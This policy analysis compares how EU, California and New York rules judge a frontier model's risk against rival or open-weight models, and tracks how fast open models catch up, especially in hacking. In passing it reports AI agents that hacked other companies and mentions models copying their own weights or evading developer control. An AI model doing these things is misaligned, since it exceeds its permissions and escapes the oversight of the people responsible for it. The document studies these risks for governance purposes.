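The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer can show that it complies by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in 2025. The Code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers.

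The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, lists four risks that a developer must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer may proceed only if it determines that the risks stemming from its model are acceptable. It writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, but for these four risks it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do.

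### Comparison with a safe model

Some duties become lighter if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To serve as a reference, a model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules.
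- The developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for any other model if the developer has everything it would need to assess it fully, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the new model with the reference separately for each risk. The new model passes only if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm. It must also score no higher than the reference on quick tests of general ability and of the relevant dangerous ability, although the developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, and must leave a margin for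 measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference.

This is almost the opposite of OpenAI's and Google's clauses on rivals. A dangerous rival model with poor safeguards triggers those clauses, but it could not be a safe reference.

A developer whose model qualifies does not have to bring in independent evaluators to test for that risk before release, or give them free access to the model afterwards. It also does not have to publish a summary of its report, and if the model qualifies for every risk identified, it can skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. The required level of safety stays the same, and the developer still has to assess the model itself, maintain appropriate safeguards and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

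If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The conditions have two weaknesses. A model from before the Code can be a reference even if nobody assessed it properly, as long as there are no reasonable grounds for thinking it too dangerous. The Code also doesn't clearly prevent a developer from using one similarly safe model as the reference for the next, so after a series of "minor" gains the last model could be some way beyond the first.

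### Security and open-weight models

The Code allows a much looser comparison for security, which here means protecting weights against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not that open-weight model is safe.

This is a post-AI baseline, so a closed model that needs protection in January could be exempt by June because another company has published a stronger open-weight model. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. The commitment also covers the danger that a model copies its own weights out of the company's control, and the exemption makes less sense there, as with Google's security provision.

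A model that equals the best open-weight model is not exempt, although a strict marginal-risk argument would exempt it too. The stricter rule is sensible because equality is hard to establish. The modified gpt-oss, for example, roughly matched its open rivals on some biology tests and beat them on others. But the Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths, such as a closed model that is worse than an open one at biology but better at hacking. It also requires no safety margin for this comparison, although it requires one for comparisons with reference models.

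### Can a rival's model justify weaker safeguards?

Williams and colleagues concluded that the Code appears to let developers compare their models with open models for security, but that it is less clear whether developers may do the same for safety. The Code does not expressly allow or forbid developers to relax safety safeguards, such as refusals and misuse filters, because of a rival.

A developer that wanted to judge its model's risk against the systems already accessible could start with the EU Code's description of the weapons risk, which includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. The Code doesn't specify the baseline. If an open model has already lowered the barriers, a second model with the same abilities may lower them very little. The developer could add that safeguards need only be "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary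 for their purpose. A filter is arguably unnecessary if everyone it stops can use the open model instead.

The case against this reading seems stronger. A risk can stem from one model even if another model poses it too. The drafters also wrote an exemption based on open-weight models from the security requirements but not from the safety ones. And a developer can't drop its safeguards by pointing to a safe reference model, so it would be odd if it could do so by pointing to a dangerous rival model.

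Elsewhere, the Code uses other models as a reason for more caution. For instance, a serious incident involving a similar model can require a developer to update its own risk report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based mainly on the Code, applies the same idea to biology. It presumes that a model has reached a dangerous tier if it scores about as well as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, because the developers of those models had already treated them as possibly dangerous.

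A developer could still write the more permissive reading into its own criteria and wait for the AI Office to object. The developer would have to explain in its report why it considered the risks acceptable, but officials might not see that explanation until the day of release.

Even the Code's scope depends partly on other models, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. An ability to help with weapons could therefore stop counting as "systemic" under the Act once ordinary models have it, even though it would be just as dangerous. The experts who led the Code's drafting urged the Commission to apply the rules only to risks specific to the frontier. But the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is covered, no matter how far it has fallen behind the frontier.

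### California's exclusion for public information

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

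- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes the risk from information that anyone can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Every chatbot and open-weight language model discussed so far fits that description.

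If a new model explains a step in making a toxin, the exclusion applies when a textbook gives much the same explanation, but not when the only other source is a rival's model, even one that anyone can download. For dangerous information, the law therefore compares the new model with a world that has books, websites and published research but no foundation models. The NTIA took the opposite approach and left out any risk that existing open models already posed.

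The definition only approximates a pre-AI baseline. A specialised AI tool that only designs proteins is probably not a foundation model, so information available from it could count as public. The baseline also has no fixed date. If somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so the definition would no longer cover the risk from that information. The law doesn't settle this, and a court might instead look at where the information originally came from.

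The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply to a model that carries out a cyberattack itself or escapes control. It may not cover a model that diagnoses why a particular experiment failed, because no textbook contains that advice in a similar form.

The law sets no explicit baseline for anything outside the exclusion. A developer could argue that its model doesn't "materially contribute" to an attack that would have happened anyway with a rival's model. This argument is weak for information, because the legislature considered alternative sources and deliberately left out foundation models. It is more arguable for cyberattacks, though a contribution can be material in the ordinary sense even if the attack was possible without it.

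The definition determines what a developer has to assess and disclose, but SB 53 does not ban releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it deploys a new model. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so its framework could include a clause like OpenAI's on rivals without breaking this law, but it would then be legally required to follow the clause's conditions.

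### New York's two versions

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It had no exclusion for public information and no stated baseline for comparing risk.

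Under that version, harm from a person's misuse of the model counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the person's conduct. A developer might have argued that nothing it did could have prevented an attack for which a rival's model was also available. The word "unreasonable" could also have led to comparisons with what other companies were releasing.

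The governor objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, dropped the ban and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the exclusion for public information. The new definition gives New York a clearer baseline, but that baseline would have mattered most in applying the ban.

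New York still differs from California in requiring developers to describe their frameworks "in detail" and to report serious incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, but neither difference affects the baseline.

### A release that matches an open-weight model in biology

Suppose a large US company has signed the EU Code and wants to release a model, M, in Europe, California and New York. M is about as capable, in general and in biology, as W, an open-weight model from another developer. Either model can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon, including some that no book or website provides.

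| | EU Code | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company assess M's biological risk? | Yes, in full before release | Yes, under its own framework | Yes, under its own framework |
| Can it subtract the risk that W already poses? | Unclear | Not for information available only from foundation models | Same as California |
| Does W exempt M from security duties? | No, because M is not inferior to W | No such exemption | No such exemption |
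| Must it hold M back if the risk is too high? | Yes | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it |

In Europe, the company might first try to use W as a safe reference model. That would probably fail, because W's ability to help with a weapon gives reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. If M were better than W in general, M would fail the comparison anyway, even if their biology scores were identical. The company would therefore need independent evaluators, unless it searched for qualified ones and found none.

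The Code's ambiguity matters most if the company wants to publish M's weights. The security duties end on publication, but the safety safeguards must be robust enough for the company's release method, including against people who retrain the model. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed that a capable attacker could remove almost all of a model's refusals. The company would then have little to rely on except the argument that W is already available, and the Code doesn't make clear whether that argument is acceptable. METR's template would rule out publishing the weights of a model this dangerous, but developers don't have to adopt that rule.

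California would let the company publish M's weights if the company's own framework allowed it. The company would have to disclose a summary of its assessment, and it could not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It could truthfully write that M adds little to what W offers. If it wrote that M poses no catastrophic risk because W exists, it would be using a baseline that the law excludes, and its defence would be that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. From January, New York would treat the release much the same way. Neither state would require the company to explain how M and W together affect the total risk.

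### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The first test of these powers concerns the containment of AI agents, not the baseline for judging a model's risk. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the Commission's response to incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked other companies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and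 could open formal investigations that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

These cases are unlikely to settle whether a developer may relax its misuse filters because of a rival's model, since neither company would gain much by comparing its breaches with the other's.

The states could clarify the baseline sooner. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers, not the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office has more freedom because it can write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider further reporting requirements. It could make developers state the baseline they used in each risk assessment, which neither state's law expressly requires.

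## How small increases add up when the baseline moves

When New York writes its rules, it could adopt a recommendation that Jide Alaga and Michael Chen made to developers in 2025, which was to make clear whether they were using a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline. In their workshop paper, *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (cited by Williams and colleagues as *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*), they found developers' frameworks inconsistent. They also wanted developers to be more open about the factors behind each risk and to prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it became unacceptably high.

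The central worry about shifting towards post-AI baselines was that each model could look only slightly more dangerous than what was already available, while the total risk from all of them became unacceptable.

### Twenty releases

As an invented example, suppose the chance of some kind of AI-assisted disaster starts at 0.1% a year, and each new model raises it by 10% of its previous level.

| After release number | Yearly risk | Rise over the previous release | Rise over the starting level |
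|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.26% | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 0.67% | 10% | 573% |

If each of twenty releases raises the risk by 10% over the previous level, the final risk is 6.7 times the starting level. Every developer could truthfully report an increase of only 10%, but a comparison with the fixed starting level shows the full rise.

Although each release raises the risk by the same 10%, the absolute increase grows from 0.01 percentage points for the first release to 0.06 for the twentieth. This is another reason to state increases in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends. Small absolute increases still add up, though. If every release added just 0.01 points, twenty of them would triple the risk, from 0.1% to 0.3%.

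Several other groups have described the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* calls it "risk creep", in which many models each stay below the threshold for a new danger but together raise the risk significantly. Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up, and think it more likely when no regulator monitors the total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged as marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* called this "one approach" and warned that increases that look acceptable can add up to a substantial total.

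These sources show that a post-AI baseline allows this kind of accumulation, which is reason enough to worry about it. But they partly draw on one another, and none of them measures how much aggregate risk has risen.

Better defences could also offset some of the increase. The 2026 report's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping offline backups, though it found little concrete evidence of how well such measures work against AI-related harms. A sensible baseline should take account of defences, as Anthropic's original 2023 policy did. It allowed a model's danger rating to fall as defences improved, but not because other companies had released dangerous language models.

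### Smaller steps and more developers

A limit on the risk each release may add doesn't limit how fast risk grows. As *marginal risk is bs* points out, a developer can raise risk just as fast by making smaller increases more often. If a rule allowed each release to raise the risk by at most 5%, developers could replace the twenty increases of 10% with forty of just under 5% and reach the same level of risk. Smaller increases are also harder to detect. Meta's hacking study of 62 people could have missed a modest effect, and a long series of modest effects could each be reported as "no significant uplift".

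The essay suggests that a developer working alone could instead be limited in how fast it raises the risk, though its author had not seen anyone propose this. With several developers, the limit would have to cover their combined increase. In the essay's example, ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, or about 10% together. If these increases compound, the risk more than triples in a year. One company alone would raise it by about 13%.

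Regulators in other industries have also had to divide a total risk into parts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how the US used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast from a rocket launch. The US later replaced them with a single combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three. The paper draws the general lesson that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer of the ways things can go wrong, because it covers a smaller part of the total risk.

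The same reasoning could apply to AI releases. If a society would accept a certain increase in risk over a year and expected twenty releases, each could use only a twentieth of it on average. Someone would have to set the total and divide it among companies, which would be politically difficult, and companies would have to state their limits in comparable terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every developer it assessed less than 25% for defining acceptable risk in a way that outsiders could verify. It marked Google DeepMind down partly because the company's framework allowed it to justify deploying a model by how little risk the model added relative to competitors.

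Accumulated increases in risk are particularly hard to undo when a model's weights are open. Websites such as Hugging Face can remove the files, which is a significant barrier to casual misuse according to the 2026 report, but determined people can still find copies.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects to deciding on an open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one, calling this "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". GPT-2 is a mild example, since OpenAI was reassured by the small step between the model's last two versions.

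The paper warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the overall risk from AI grow exponentially. This would happen if each release could add a fixed percentage to the existing risk, whereas a fixed absolute allowance would make risk grow linearly. According to the paper, comparisons with other models could still be valuable for assessing a particular release, as long as they aren't the only basis for the decision.

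### When the total risk is already very high

Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is 99.2%. If one developer stopped, the chance would still be 96%, so each can say that its marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points. These marginal risks add up to 9.6 points, which leaves 89.6 points of the total risk that no developer has to account for.

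The table varies the risk from each developer while keeping the three identical and independent.

| Risk from each developer alone | Total risk from all three | What each adds to the other two | Sum of the three additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 2.94 points |
| 10% | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 24.3 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points | 37.5 points |
| 80% | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 9.6 points |
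| 90% | 99.9% | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |

Marginal risk fairly reflects how dangerous a developer is when the risks are small, but it almost disappears when they are very large, because disaster is then likely whatever any one developer does. A developer in the bottom row adds less risk than one in the top row, despite being ninety times as dangerous. A limit on marginal risk alone could therefore stop developers in the middle of the table and let those at the bottom continue.

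This is a simplified version of a three-developer example from a comment on the essay *marginal risk is bs*. The essay had claimed that, with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk would be only three to ten times smaller than the total. In the commenter's example, it was 31 times smaller. The essay's author accepted the correction, which weakens the argument that even a marginal share of the risk would look unacceptable but strengthens the case against using marginal risk as the standard.

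Another commenter objected that nobody justifies building advanced AI this way, and that developers build it because they believe their involvement makes a good outcome more likely, as Anthropic argues. The author replied that the criticism was aimed at how institutions use marginal risk to justify unacceptable risks, rather than at anyone's personal reasons. That reply seems fair, since several companies have written marginal-risk comparisons into their frameworks.

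The most useful reply came from the commenter who supplied the numbers, who pointed out that marginal risk leaves out the possibility that developers stop together. In the 80% example, stopping together would remove the whole 99.2% risk, more than ten times the sum of the reductions that the three developers could each achieve by stopping alone.

The author added that risks this high might make the situation a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part. Each would join if sure that the others would too, but a hunter who doubts them will go after a hare instead.

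A developer would have little reason to be the first to take an 80% risk of killing everyone, including itself. If two others were already taking the same risk, stopping would reduce the total risk only from 99.2% to 96%, so the developer might continue. All three would prefer that nobody built the system, and none would have a reason to break an agreement it trusted. They would mainly need a way to check that the others had stopped, such as inspections. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need penalties.

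This works only if the developers believe the 80% figure. A company that puts its own risk at 2% and expects enormous benefits may want to go ahead even if everyone else stops. The example also keeps each developer's risk constant as more join. The essay's author suspects that more competition would encourage each developer to take more risks, in which case the third adds more risk than the table shows.

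### Counting on future releases

So far the baseline has included only existing systems. A developer might also want to include models it expects rivals to release soon, since these could make its own restraint pointless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this reasoning can become circular.

Suppose two companies have each built a model that, if released, would create a 2% yearly chance of disaster. The models are perfect substitutes, so releasing both would be no worse than releasing one. Each company is willing to add up to 0.5 percentage points of risk. If the first is 80% sure that the second will release its model anyway, it sees only a 20% chance that its own release will make a difference, so it expects to add 0.4 points and goes ahead. The second company reasons the same way. The risk rises from zero to 2%, although each company expected to add only 0.4 points.

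Suppose instead that each company thinks the other is only 50% likely to release. Each expects its release to add a full point of risk, so both hold back and the risk stays at zero. The models are the same in both cases, and only the companies' expectations about each other differ. In the first case, each company's prediction came true, so neither would have reason to think it had made a mistake.

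A simple way to break the circle is to count only the systems that people can use on the day of the decision. The first company to release would then have to justify the full 2 points. The second could still report that it added nothing, so the rule doesn't remove the advantage of going second.

The paper accepts that companies will consider whether a competitor is about to release a similar model, but lists this among considerations unrelated to risks to society. Leaving it out of the risk estimate would make the reasoning easier to examine. A board could still decide to release a dangerous model because a rival was about to release a similar one, but it couldn't call the model low-risk for that reason.

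### Why the rail rule does not creep

GAMAB, the European transport principle, also compares new systems with existing ones, but it permits no increase in risk. If a railway replaced its signalling system twenty times and followed the rule each time, the twentieth system would be no more dangerous than the first. Any improvement would make the standard stricter for later systems.

A developer using a post-AI baseline can usually proceed if its model adds only a small amount of risk, but releasing that model raises the baseline for the next developer. The rail rule also compares a new system with the state of the art, whereas clauses like OpenAI's compare it with a rival that has poor safeguards, and that comparison can start a race to the bottom.

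An AI developer could adopt a version of the rail rule for closed models. A more capable model would pass if better safeguards kept its remaining risk no higher than its predecessor's. This would be much harder with open weights, because people can remove the safeguards. The rule would therefore block most open models with greater dangerous abilities than existing ones. Supporters of open models would reasonably object that the rule ignores the models' benefits, though the same objection applies to any rule that considers only risk.

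The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as stringent as the industry's current ones, and share enough information for others to do the same. This sounds similar to the rail rule, but it compares safeguards rather than risk. If an old model and a new one both have filters that stop 95% of dangerous requests, their safeguards are equally good. But the new model could still give much more dangerous answers to the other 5%, and it would then fail the rail rule.

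The rail rule works best when a new system replaces an old one, as in the cases *MARIA* covers. Even then, an organisation that accepted a slightly riskier system at each upgrade would still accumulate risk unless it kept comparing new systems with the original process. When old AI models stay in use alongside new ones, total risk can grow even if every model meets the rule, as with the two careless biology laboratories.

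### What the post-AI baseline gets right

The post-AI baseline is still the right one for working out what withholding a single model would prevent, which a comparison with 2023 can't show. Williams and colleagues say that people in biosecurity occasionally reason the same way. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk, whereas a laboratory working with a new pathogen adds a new danger. The researchers note that these laboratories, unlike AI developers, operate under strict regulatory oversight.

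A fixed baseline also becomes less useful for comparing models as they all improve. If every new model gives an attacker far more help than the tools of 2023 did, they all count as dangerous, and the comparison can't distinguish a major advance from another model much like those already released. A government with few expert testers would need that distinction to decide which models to test.

The usual post-AI comparison leaves out a release's effect on later ones. In the example of twenty releases, the fifth adds about 0.015 percentage points of risk on the day it appears. But if each later developer allows itself a 10% increase over the existing risk, the final risk is 0.67%, compared with 0.61% if the fifth release had never happened. The difference of 0.06 points is about four times what the fifth developer reported. Nobody can predict such effects exactly, but leaving them out amounts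 to assuming they are zero.

### Reporting both

A developer that reported both comparisons would show whether a danger is new and whether its own model is the main source of it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task using only the internet and a 30% chance using a new model. The increase over the pre-AI baseline is 25 percentage points.

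If an existing open model gives the novice a 28% chance, the new one adds only 2 points. Withholding it would do little, and the urgent problem is the 23 points that the older model has already added. The developer might still release its model, but it would have to tell the public about a serious danger that governments and other companies needed to address. If the best existing model gives only a 6% chance, the new one adds 24 points, and withholding it could prevent most of the danger. A report that compared the new model only with having no model would give 25 points in both cases. A report that compared it only with the best existing model would give 2 points in the first case and omit the other 23.

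Researchers already use both kinds of comparison. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate a pre-AI baseline. Researchers first use historical rates, incident reports and expert advice to estimate how each step in an attack would go without language models, then estimate how much AI changes each step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for crimes such as phishing and ransomware attacks on small companies, comparing a world without significant AI use with one in which every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. The baseline without significant AI use will become harder to estimate as more criminals use AI and the older records go out of date.

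When risks add together, comparing each system with both a world without AI and the world as it is doesn't show the total risk. Suppose ten companies each run a system with an independent 1% yearly chance of escaping human control. Each company can report that its system adds 1 percentage point of risk to a world without AI and between 0.9 and 1 point to the world as it is. Both numbers look small in every report, but the yearly chance that at least one system escapes is 9.6%. Somebody has to estimate the risk from all ten systems together to find that total.

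*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unsolved the problem of how to conceptualise risk so that it is comparable between companies and sensitive to accumulation across the whole industry. It classifies this as a shortcoming in implementation rather than a lack of scientific consensus. That is probably right about stating baselines, which developers could start doing immediately. It seems optimistic about measuring the total risk, since developers can't yet reliably estimate the absolute risk from even one of their own models. But Alaga and Chen's third recommendation doesn't require a precise measurement. Developers could agree in advance on warning signs, such as several accessible models giving novices substantial help with a weapon, and on what each company would do when those signs appeared.

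## How quickly capabilities spread, and the withheld models of 2026

Warning signs are useful only if there is time to act on them. When a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, that time is the diffusion lag, the delay before open models catch up. The lag also limits how much risk one release can add. If an open model will offer the same ability in four months anyway, releasing a model now brings the danger forward by four months.

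### Measurements of the lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Open models were four months behind on average, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

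The measured lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, shows why. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its uncertainty range was 148 to 159, so it might have been as good as Gemini 3 Pro.

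Government testers have focused on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model that was almost seven months old. AISI gave this second result less weight because it has few such simulations, and because a model can get stuck through poor planning as well as poor hacking. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

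The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the same model and found that it matched a four-month-old closed model in hacking and a six-month-old one in overall ability (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Z.ai then published GLM-5.3 in August. On Epoch's separate hacking index, it scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

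| Measured by | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

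Some of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. AISI and CAISI measured it on the day an open model came out, when it is shortest. Epoch's general figure averages the lag over every day, including the weeks between open releases. If an open model is four months behind at release and no better open model appears for two months, the lag grows to six months and averages five. This should make Epoch's figure higher than CAISI's, but Epoch's generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up lowers it.

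The choice of tests probably matters more. Developers can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or not. On a public set of software problems, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about 6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (75.3% against 81.0%). On a private test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind (41.7% against 78.0%). The private test may have been better at separating strong models, but *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

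Lag estimates can only include models that researchers have been able to test. Epoch warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models, which makes the measured lag too short. A lag measured from the first public closed model with an ability leaves out any earlier period when an unpublished model already had it, as DeepMind's Gopher did in 2020.

All these comparisons allow the open model to run on expensive servers. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch thought the practical lag might be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, far too many for such a card. This offers only limited protection, because an attacker can rent a server or pay somebody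 else to run the model. Private hardware matters most to someone who wants to leave no record with a hosting company.

Open models can also be cheaper to use once they catch up. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. An attacker who can afford many more attempts may get more from a model than you would expect from its score.

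### What shortens and lengthens the lag

A developer can avoid repeating much of the research behind a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. This requires access to the stronger model, so a public release can help rivals even when the weights stay secret. Withholding a model from the public may therefore slow the developer's competitors as well as people who would misuse it.

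Training a model to a given level of capability also takes less computation than it used to. In Epoch AI's data, the open Kimi K2.5 from January 2026 scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 from the previous July, 148.2 against 147.4. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation to train. It labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if that estimate is ten times too high, the reduction would still be large. The figures don't show how much of the reduction came from better methods and how much from learning from other companies' models.

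Z.AI may have needed little outside help to build GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company trained GLM-5.2 further without changing its design. The model practised on simulated tasks, and automatic graders rewarded it for solving them. Within two months, Z.AI's score on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The company had aimed to make the model better at finding flaws and had not planned such a large gain in exploiting them. Z.AI has not disclosed the training data, so distillation could still have played a part. But if this kind of training is enough, withholding a leading model's answers will delay competitors less than its developer hopes.

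Theft can remove the lag. A thief who copies a closed model's weights gains its capabilities immediately, and so does everyone else if the thief publishes the weights.

The newest obstacle is a US rule on chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to chips they could not import. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access completely. All the measurements above predate the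 rule. Since the leading open models are mostly Chinese, the rule could lengthen the lag considerably, unless American developers release comparable open models.

China may also restrict AI exports. In October 2026 it proposed draft rules that include a ban on exporting AI technology for generating malware and limits on tools that help find software flaws, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It is unclear how the rules would apply to a general-purpose model that is also good at hacking.

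### One capability through 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on them without human help. It did not release the model to the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected the ability to spread to many other models and wanted to give defenders a head start. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave access to dozens of organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase.

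The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI and Global Security* noted reports that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, was already close to Mythos Preview on some tests. Mythos Preview completely took over AISI's simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 3, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done. In CAISI's later tests, GPT-5.5 scored higher on hacking puzzles (70.5% against 65.6%) but was well behind at building exploits. By late June, OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

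Meanwhile, the US government was deciding who could use the most capable models. Mowshowitz reports that the White House had refused to let Anthropic widen access to Mythos, and that officials from the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were fighting over who should be in charge. Germany wanted access, and he believed, without much confidence, that the US government was blocking it. The government also restricted Anthropic's next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but later lifted the restrictions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. By August, both companies required organisations to register before using the models that were best at exploiting flaws.

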